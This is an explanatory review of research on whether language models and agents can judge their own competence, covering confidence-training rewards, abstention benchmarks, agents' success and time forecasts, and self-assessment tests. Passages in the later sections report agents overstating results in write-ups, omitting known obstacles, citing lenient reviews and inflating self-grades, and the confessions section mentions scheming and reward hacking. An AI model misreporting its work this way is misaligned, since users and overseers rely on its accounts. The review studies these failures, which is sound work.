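RL-ARC has the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. If the answer is right, the reward includes a penalty for any difference between the two. If the answer is wrong, there is an extra penalty for confidence in the reasoning.

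With these additions, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40% confidence. Since these models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, a push towards lower confidence could explain part of the improvement in ECE. It can't easily explain why Qwen3's AUROC in mathematics also rose, from 0.76 to 0.83, so RL-ARC probably improves discrimination in some cases too.

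Developers can lower a model's confidence while still using proper scoring. Tan and colleagues designed several proper rewards, some of which penalise overconfidence more heavily than equally large underconfidence. Models trained on these were generally less overconfident. Such a reward is useful when users are likely to act on wrong answers, but a model can't learn from it which unfamiliar questions deserve less confidence.

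### Hedges that readers can interpret

Most people don't want a percentage after every sentence, and a long answer may need several different hedges. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore judges a model's hedges by their effect on readers. A text counts as calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated predictions about related questions.

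They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, they sampled many paragraphs on a topic from the model and had a stronger model combine them into one, with hedges that reflected how often each claim appeared. If nine out of ten paragraphs named the same band, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that name. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write hedged paragraphs of its own.

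Reinforcement learning then improved the hedges. After Llama wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. A logarithmic reward is safe here because it depends on that probability, not on whether the model's chosen answer was right, so the model can't improve its score by being reliably wrong. A paragraph that leads the reader to give the true answer a 60% chance gets a reward of about −0.5, while a useless one that leaves it at 1% gets about −4.6.

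Band and colleagues compared this model with one they had trained to give correct answers without hedges. Readers of the hedged paragraphs made predictions that were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. This was true for both crowdworkers and simulated readers, although the training had used only simulated ones. With simulated readers, it was also true for science and biomedical questions. The researchers had told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to people who depend on the model for an answer.

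The model also hedged sensibly when asked for short biographies, a task it wasn't trained on. But Band and colleagues acknowledge that it was more accurate there partly because its claims were vaguer. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the unhedged model gave specific years for his moves between teams. The hedged model left out the years and gave a 50% chance that he had designed cars for "teams like Williams, Benetton, and Lotus". Vague claims are easier to get right but may not answer the reader's question, so tests of calibration should also measure how informative the text is.

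### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some questions can't be answered with any amount of knowledge. If someone says that a vet prescribed their dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, the right reply is to ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some leave out necessary details, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. The datasets also include answerable questions, to check that models don't refuse everything.

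None of the 20 models tested abstained reliably, and larger versions of Llama did no better than smaller ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one called s1.1, abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where they often invented the missing information. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

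The training reward is the most likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of one openly documented model and found that abstention fell after the stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable answers. If every training problem has an answer, a model is never rewarded for pointing out that one is missing. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to prevent models from detecting that a question is unanswerable, since they often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information.

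Newer open models still show the effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. On average, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. All the reasoning models also abstained less accurately than the 83 people in a small experiment. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because their form asked outright whether each question was answerable, while the models were told only in general terms that information might be missing.

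The models typically identified what information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small models with a reward that penalises further reasoning after that point. Correct abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and chains of thought became 44% shorter, while the models remained about as good at answering answerable questions. The training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of unanswerable requests.

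There is less evidence on leading commercial models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 images and robot instructions, with some instructions impossible or ambiguous, and found that the model abstained less often at higher reasoning effort. Kirichenko and colleagues had found mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's older o1. But reasoning models can learn to abstain on factual questions, as OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. The loss of abstention therefore seems to result from what developers reward, which they can change.

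Instructions also help. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt listing the situations in which a model should not answer, and it increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless refusals. They doubt that the prompt fixes the models' reasoning about uncertainty, but it is an easy measure for anyone who can't retrain a model.

### Rewarding confessions separately

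RLCR scores the answer and the confidence together, so a badly weighted penalty can lead a model to give worse answers. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded honesty separately. After the model answered, they asked it for a "confession", a full account of how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the answer's reward, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it guessed or took a shortcut.

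The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on hallucination, instruction following, scheming and reward hacking. When its main answer contained a lie or left out a shortcoming, the model often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward, and this may not hold if a model can invent a cover story that the grader believes.

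Confessions can also reveal only the faults a model recognizes. A model can admit to making up a reference if it knows it did so, but it can't report that a birthplace it confidently recalled is wrong. Confessions are therefore better suited to exposing bluffs and disobeyed instructions than honest mistakes.

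## Can models tell in advance whether they will succeed at a task?

An estimate of whether an agent will succeed is most useful before it starts work. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. It may spend minutes or hours trying to fix a software fault, and someone pays for that time even if the repair fails. A model can answer a factual question in seconds, so a failed attempt wastes little time or money.

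Such estimates are hard to test because a reasoning model asked whether it could solve a short problem may solve it in its chain of thought and then report the result. To avoid this, *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) forbids the model to work on the problem and caps the length of its reply. Other researchers turn reasoning off, or choose tasks too long to solve by thinking alone.

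### Estimates before a single task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short programming tasks. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task, warning that a later failure would have serious consequences, and separately had it write the program. All the models ran with reasoning turned off.

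Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most could still distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would not better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in general capability, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. However, discrimination was poor in the least capable Claude models, and most Claude models discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. A model's general capability therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well it predicts its own success.

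### Taking work when failure costs money

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before each decision the model stated its chance of success, and its earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation. The researchers arranged the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If $h$ is the share of solvable contracts it accepts and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones, then

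$$\text{expected profit per contract} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - f)$$

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. A model with perfect foresight earns $0.50 per contract.

The formula shows how a model can earn more without getting better at ranking tasks. Suppose it accepts 90% of the solvable contracts and 70% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of $0.10. If it requires more confidence before accepting, it might accept 70% and 30%, for a profit of $0.20. Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 3.5. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose although its discrimination did not. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and its profit was about zero, even though every model was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.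 All the models continued to predict success rates above 50%.

The models did mostly act on their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold $t$ such that the model accepted contracts above it and declined those below it. The best thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They also reveal how much the model disliked losses. At the threshold, accepting and declining must be equally attractive, so if $u(w)$ is the value the model places on having $w$ dollars,

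$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

A model that accepts a contract only when it estimates at least a 70% chance of success is treating the loss of a dollar as about 2.3 times as important as the gain of one. Every model was risk-averse in this sense, which partly offset its overconfidence. Risk aversion also explains why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's estimates led it to decline so many more contracts.

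Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given estimates that were too high. One of their two tests provides no evidence for this. It checks whether the calculated value of money rises with wealth, which it always will, because the right-hand side of the equation is positive for any threshold between 0 and 100%. The good fit of the thresholds does support the conclusion, but the models wrote each decision immediately after the estimate, in the same reply, which probably encouraged consistency.

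The choice of tasks also limits what we can learn from the profits. To give every model the same contracts, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They left out the other 676, on which the models differed. A model could therefore do well by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

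### Estimates during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimates of whether it would succeed to improve once it had read the code and tried a few things. They tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and gave an estimate after each one.

Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve. But their confidence then slowly rose on the other tasks too, and this discrimination fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than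 after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied three newer agents on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes about 100 lines across four files. A second copy of each agent's model estimated the agent's chance of success. Before the work, it could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the agent's progress. Afterwards, it saw the finished code changes and either reviewed them normally or searched them for bugs.

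| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After a normal review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
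| After a normal review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The models' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but the drop was a poor guide to which tasks they would fail. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it solved and by 38 on tasks it failed, when it should have fallen more on the failures. At the 75% mark, its average estimate was too low. Only Gemini got better during the work at distinguishing tasks it would solve from tasks it would fail.

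Claude models' confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. The studies differed in their models, tasks and point of view. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of the model to look through an unfinished attempt for signs of confusion, which most unfinished attempts contain.

Success is hard to predict partly because agents change their approach during a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that early uncertainty could not predict failure on long search tasks, and suggests this is partly because agents abandon one line of search for another. When they do, their doubt about the first line is weak evidence about the final answer.

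Even when a model's confidence separates successes from failures well, it may reflect only how hard each task is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this with small Qwen agents doing simulated household chores. In the first few steps, the agents' confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, but it separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.46. Over whole attempts, the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better than confidence did, because successful and failed attempts tend to differ in length.

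Agents' activations may hold more information about whether they will succeed than their stated estimates do. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the activations of three small open models to predict whether the models succeeded at programming and database tasks. Their predictions were better than those from methods that use only the generated text and its probabilities. One of their two methods summarises how the activations change during an attempt, so it is better suited to catching failures than to avoiding attempts that would fail.

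### Why reviewing finished work did not help

In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, all three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after a normal review of the finished patch than when they had seen only the task. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the patch didn't help. Even that is surprising, because a reviewer with the patch has strictly more information.

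The likely reason is that a patch written by a capable model looks right even when it is wrong. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the estimating model gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the exact name the browser engine required. The reviewing model gave 82% after reading a neat, coherent patch, but the patch failed. Normal reviewers tended to list a patch's good features and seldom tried to break it.

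Asking the reviewer to look for bugs changed what it checked. In a library catalogue program, a one-line patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields the program retrieves. This patch also failed, but the normal reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

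Prompting a model to look for bugs could also lower all its estimates by the same amount, which would improve calibration without revealing anything about a particular patch. This happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, so those two models probably found real bugs, although neither difference is statistically significant on its own. The search cost about $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for a normal review.

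A preference for its own work doesn't explain a model's overconfidence here. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Some of this difference may be justified, since GPT's patches succeeded more often in the main experiment, but all four averages were too high.

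### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a successful repair scores 1 point and a failed one loses 1 point. After reviewing its patches, Gemini estimated their chance of success at 77% on average, which implies an expected gain of 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 points per task. It succeeded on 22% of tasks, for an average loss of 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 points per task.

An agent that estimates a 77% chance of success when its actual rate is 22% would also accept far too little payment. If a failure costs 1, an attempt is worthwhile when success pays more than $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the chance of success. That minimum is about 0.30 at 77% and about 3.55 at 22%. Searching for bugs would reduce the error, but if success also pays 1, an average estimate of 62% still implies an expected gain of 0.24 per task. Only Claude's average estimate after a search for bugs, 47%, was low enough to make a typical task look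 unprofitable, as it was.

An agent's past success rate is a better forecast than any of these estimates. Forecasting a 22% chance of success for every Gemini patch would give a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.65 for Gemini's normal review and 0.51 for its search for bugs. The same holds for the other two models. An agent can't use a constant forecast to pick out the tasks worth attempting, but at these stakes the forecast would at least keep it from attempting them all.

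A record of past success is useful only if it is recent and specific to the kind of task, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If they gained 1 point for each success and lost 1 for each failure, they would gain an average of 0.58 points per task on the first kind of work and lose 0.50 on the second.

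### How long will it take?

Agents also misjudge their own speed. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and documentation, and first write down how many minutes this would take. Claude predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5.

Claude's average looks good mostly by luck. Both models tended to guess about an hour and a half regardless of the program, and Claude's runs happened to last about that long. When one program took twice as long as another, Claude's estimate for it was only about 18% higher, and GPT-5.5's was about 14% higher.

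Newer models also overestimated how long they would take on a more varied set of 235 tasks. In successful runs, Claude Fable 5's predictions were 3.1 times too long and GPT-5.6 Sol's were 9.9 times too long. Their estimates for a skilled person were three to four times longer than their estimates for themselves. The estimates therefore account for models being faster than people, but greatly understate the difference. General optimism can't explain these errors, because it would lead to underestimates.

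Agents were much better at estimating afterwards how long they had taken when they could consult the session's records. Their errors grew when they had only a transcript, and doubled again when the transcript contained no times. They seem to work out durations largely from written evidence, such as file timestamps.

In the program-rebuilding tests, the agents also graded themselves. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results by about 20% on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself more than 90 when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, but it averaged 96.8%, so it had almost no room to guess too high. On one program where both newer models did poorly, scoring 7% and 14.5%, each guessed about 70%.

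### Reports on finished work

Open-ended work has no test suite to show whether it succeeded, so users depend more on the agent's own account. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both models' write-ups overstated their results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them less likely to revise it.

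Agents don't always fix the weaknesses they recognise in their own work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment by Peter Kirgis and others in which agents had six days to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents' own reviews had raised many of the same objections, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they stopped with more than half of their budget unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that one paper went through ten rounds of self-review without a recommendation to accept it, and that the agents' final reports cited the most lenient of the outside review tools. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, but this can't explain why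 the agents didn't fix the problems they had found themselves.

Models can also misjudge originality. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in a biology exercise. It overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

Other reports are incomplete because the model leaves out an obstacle it knows about. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found them more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) explains that this happened in two tests, where the models more often failed to mention, for example, that a file they needed was missing. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent,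 substantially reduced the omissions. If an instruction is enough to make a model report an obstacle, the model had the information and failed to report it, which is easier to fix than a bug it never noticed.

### Forecasting the world and forecasting oneself

Models forecast their own work poorly but have done well at forecasting world events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests on questions such as whether a law will pass by a certain date. AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup in September 2026 (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

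These contests test whole forecasting systems, which their developers can give search tools and adjust after each round of results. Barkan and Kaddour simply prompted older models for a number, so the contrast partly reflects differences in effort and in the age of the models. The rebuilding tests and Epoch's findings show that newer models still misjudge their own work, but nobody in these studies put as much effort into a model's forecasts about itself as contestants put into forecasts about elections.

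A model that forecasts world events well may still be poor at predicting its own success. Forecasters of world events can start from how often similar events happened before, and a model's training text contains much of this history. The text contains much less about the model itself, which did not exist when people wrote most of it. Instead, it describes earlier models and human programmers. An agent's abilities also depend on its tools, which may change after training. Starting from human working times and correcting them too little could explain why a model's time estimates are several times too long.

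A second reason is that whatever causes a model to fail can also distort its forecast of its own success. An agent that misunderstands how a program works can write a faulty patch and, because of the same misunderstanding, believe the patch is correct. By contrast, a forecaster who misreads a news report doesn't change whether a law passes. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, all three models predicted the same outcome before the work on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Averaging forecasts works well when their errors differ, but here it would have preserved the shared error.

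The first problem should be easier to fix than the second, because developers can supply the missing history. XConf does this by looking up a model's record on similar past tasks, which improves the model's confidence estimates. But a record helps only if the model gives it enough weight. In the contract experiment, GPT-4.1 could see its earlier failures but still accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the beginning.

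## What would self-knowledge of competence require?

Self-knowledge of competence is the ability to predict which questions or tasks one will get right, and to act on the prediction. A model can have some parts of this ability without the others. The table lists six proposed requirements, each with an experiment that could show that a model doesn't meet it.

| The estimate must... | Experiment | The model fails if... |
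|---|---|---|
| track the model's own ability | Take two equally accurate models and find questions that only one of them expects to get right | the more confident model does no better on those questions |
| separate right from wrong within a subject | Measure AUROC for each subject, among items of similar fame | AUROC is about 0.5 |
| hold on unfamiliar tasks | Fix the model, prompt and any recalibration, then write new kinds of task | its forecasts are no better than its average success rate on old tasks |
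| update with success and failure | Show the model its true record in some runs and a record with extra failures in others | its estimates are the same in both |
| govern what the model does | Vary the cost of checking an answer and of asking for help | its choices don't follow its estimates and the costs |
| survive social pressure | Have a user reject every answer, right or wrong, without reasons | AUROC drops |

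### Competence is a probability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found no fixed line between what a model can and can't do, even on easy questions, although the phrase "which questions one will get right" suggests there is one. The test has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants, and all five scored 100% when one success per group was enough.

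If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and always got the rest right, repeating them would not lower its score. If it instead had a 97% chance of being right on each independent attempt, it would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The results look more like chance failures than fixed gaps, although a model may also have failed every time on one variant in a group. Everyday error rates may well be lower, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on the test over six months.

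A model therefore needs to know its chance of success on each question. The chance of finishing a job without an error falls quickly as the number of steps grows. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 20 independent steps without an error only 54% of the time.

Randomness also limits how well anyone can predict success. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the other half. A forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.70. Some of the modest AUROCs for estimates made before an answer may therefore reflect randomness as well as poor self-knowledge. This explanation is weaker for estimates made after an answer, because the model can then examine what it wrote.

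### Ability, difficulty and fame

A model can appear to know its own limits when it is only recognising famous subjects. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked eight models 200 factual questions, half about subjects with many Wikipedia page views and half about subjects with very few. When rating their confidence from 1 to 5, the models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. Within each group, their confidence did not vary with fame.

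Among the obscure subjects, confidence correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had answered the question correctly beforehand, explaining only about 2% of the variation in actual knowledge. If a model knew half of the facts and its ratings were roughly bell-shaped, this correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58.

Across both groups, GPT-4o's confidence correlated more with fame (0.31) than with knowledge (0.21), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's correlated about equally with fame (0.38) and knowledge (0.39). The study probably understates what models can report, because they gave their ratings while viewing a document that contradicted the right answer, and because the rating scale was coarse (91% of Gemini's ratings were 5).

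Difficulty causes the same problem as fame. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six tests, including general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and compared the models in pairs. When one model said yes to a question and the other said no, the first should have done better on it. It hardly ever did, beyond what the two models' overall difference in ability would predict.

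On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because the reasoning models worked out the answers before replying. A yes or no can't express degrees of confidence, so the test could have missed a weak private signal. The models' written reasoning contained more information than their verdicts. On three of the six tests, a simple classifier using only surface features of that reasoning matched or beat the models' own judgements.

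In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' forecasts about themselves with forecasts from other sources. Most of the nine evaluations measured conduct, such as lying under pressure, and one measured accuracy in different subjects. The table shows the correlation between forecast and result.

| Source of the forecast | Accuracy by subject | Average of the evaluations |
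|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its past results | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same results | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual results | 0.83 | 0.53 |

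A model's forecasts were no more accurate when it was asked about itself than when it was asked about AI agents in general, and the average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted its performance better than its own forecasts did. Larger models did not do detectably better. However, models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so self-knowledge could add little to forecasts of accuracy by subject. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in that accuracy was specific to one model. A good test of whether a model knows its own ability has to use questions on which comparable models differ.

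### Right and wrong within a subject

A model can have a respectable overall AUROC even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones within any subject. Suppose it gets 90% of history questions and 50% of logic questions right, and always states those figures as its confidence. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.74. But within each subject its AUROC is 0.5, so the user learns to check the logic answers but not which ones are wrong.

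The agents doing simulated household chores had a milder version of this problem, because their early confidence mostly reflected how hard each task was.

Asking models about something other than their confidence may help predict whether they will succeed. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate tasks on several dimensions, including the effort needed, and compared these ratings with the results. Effort ratings predicted success better than stated confidence did and had the lowest calibration error, with the clearest advantage on hard tasks. But these ratings may largely reflect how difficult the task is, so they could improve forecasts without telling us any more about the particular model.

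### Unfamiliar tasks and whole abilities

Calibration transfers poorly between kinds of task, even after training with RLCR. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a model for making decisions in European languages, reports a low calibration error across its European tests combined. But the gap between confidence and accuracy varied by test source, from 7 points in one direction to 9 in the other, and reached 14 points for a smaller version of the model. The paper recommends recalibrating for each new task, and recalibrating less for a new language on a known task.

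The effort of estimating competence from scratch depends on how many graded trials it takes. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) compared small Qwen models' confidence with their accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks. They also estimated accuracy on each task from a few graded questions and checked the estimate against the rest.

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
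|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on single questions | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| AUROC on single questions | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Rank correlation between confidence and accuracy over the tasks | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Average error in task accuracy, from confidence | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| From 4 graded trials | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| From 16 graded trials | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| From 64 graded trials | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

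Qwen3 4B was better than the 1.7B model on single questions but slightly worse at ranking the seven tasks. Swapping two neighbouring tasks in one of the rankings is enough to produce that gap in ranking. Regardless of these figures, good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking of tasks, just as it doesn't for single answers, because estimates that are never more than 5 points off can still put two tasks with similar scores in the wrong order.

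A few graded trials can replace a model's self-assessment when that self-assessment is poor. For the two Qwen3 models, four trials gave a better estimate of task accuracy than the models' average confidence did. But Qwen3.5's confidence was already so accurate that 16 trials gave a slightly worse estimate, and only 64 gave a better one.

Ranking similar tasks takes more data than estimating one task roughly. With $n$ graded trials and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

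$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model is 70% accurate on one task and 80% accurate on another, testing it with 16 trials on each gives a standard error of about 15 points for the difference, so the measured order could easily be wrong. Reducing that error to 5 points takes about 150 trials per task. Few developers will run that many for every task users bring, so models still need to generalise from related tasks.

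### Learning from success and failure

How far should an estimate change after new results? A simple rule treats the original estimate $p_0$ as if it rested on $m$ earlier trials. After $s$ successes in $n$ new trials, the revised estimate is

$$\frac{m\,p_0 + s}{m+n}$$

If a model estimates its success rate at 80%, gives that estimate the weight of ten trials, and then succeeds in four of ten attempts, it should lower the estimate to (8 + 4)/20, or 60%. Nobody knows the right weight for a given model, but an experimenter can vary the number of failures in the record and see whether the estimates change. The experiment should also include unrelated tasks, because a model that lowers its estimates for every task after failing at one kind of programming has become less confident in general without learning where it is weak.

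In Blandfort and Pawar's study, seeing past results improved models' forecasts about themselves, but Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same results than they did. This is some of the best evidence that the information is in the record of past results, and that a model is no better at reading that record for having produced it. It is only indirect evidence about updating, because the models read a finished record and didn't revise their estimates as results arrived.

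Training a model on its record is another way to update it, but the training can also change the behaviour that the record describes. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on the models' own measured behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour but also began to behave differently, so their forecasts partly described how they had behaved before. The gains were also mostly limited to predictions like those used in training. If the model instead looks up its record, developers can add new results without changing the model.

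### Answering, checking and asking for help

An accurate estimate of competence is useless if it doesn't affect what the model does. Most experiments on this only let the model answer or abstain, but a working assistant can also check its answer or ask someone.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A check costs 0.1 and corrects half of all errors. Asking a person who always knows the answer costs 0.8. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected scores are:

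- answering at once: $1 - 4(1-p)$
- checking first: $0.9 - 2(1-p)$
- asking: $0.2$

The model should answer at once when $p$ is above 95%, check when it is between 65% and 95%, and ask when it is below 65%. If asking carried a smaller penalty, the model should ask more often, and an experimenter can calculate how much more. Comparing a model's choices with these predictions is a stricter test than counting how often it abstains, because a model that asks for help at random would fail.

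The evidence on whether models act on their confidence is mixed. Steering a model's confidence changes how often it abstains, but reasoning models often answer questions they have recognised as unanswerable. Even a model that follows the rule perfectly can make the wrong choice if it is overconfident. In this example, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 77% when it is really 22% would check its own work when it should ask for help.

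### Social pressure

An objection is some evidence of a mistake, so a model should become less confident when a user objects. The effect of social pressure is therefore better tested by whether the order of the model's confidence estimates changes than by whether they fall. If users object to wrong answers six times as often as to right ones, a confidence of 95% should fall to 76% and one of 80% to 40%, but the first answer is still more likely to be right. AUROC depends only on this order, so it should stay the same if a user objects to every answer.

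A model that abandons most of its right answers when contradicted, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, is unlikely to pass. Models also seem unable to predict this weakness in themselves. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would give up a correct answer under pushback in various subjects. It predicted 0% for every subject, although its actual rate varied. Other models' measured rates better predicted in which subjects it would give up correct answers.

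### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

None of the six requirements specifies where an estimate must come from. It could come from introspection, or from evidence that an outsider could use equally well. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't.

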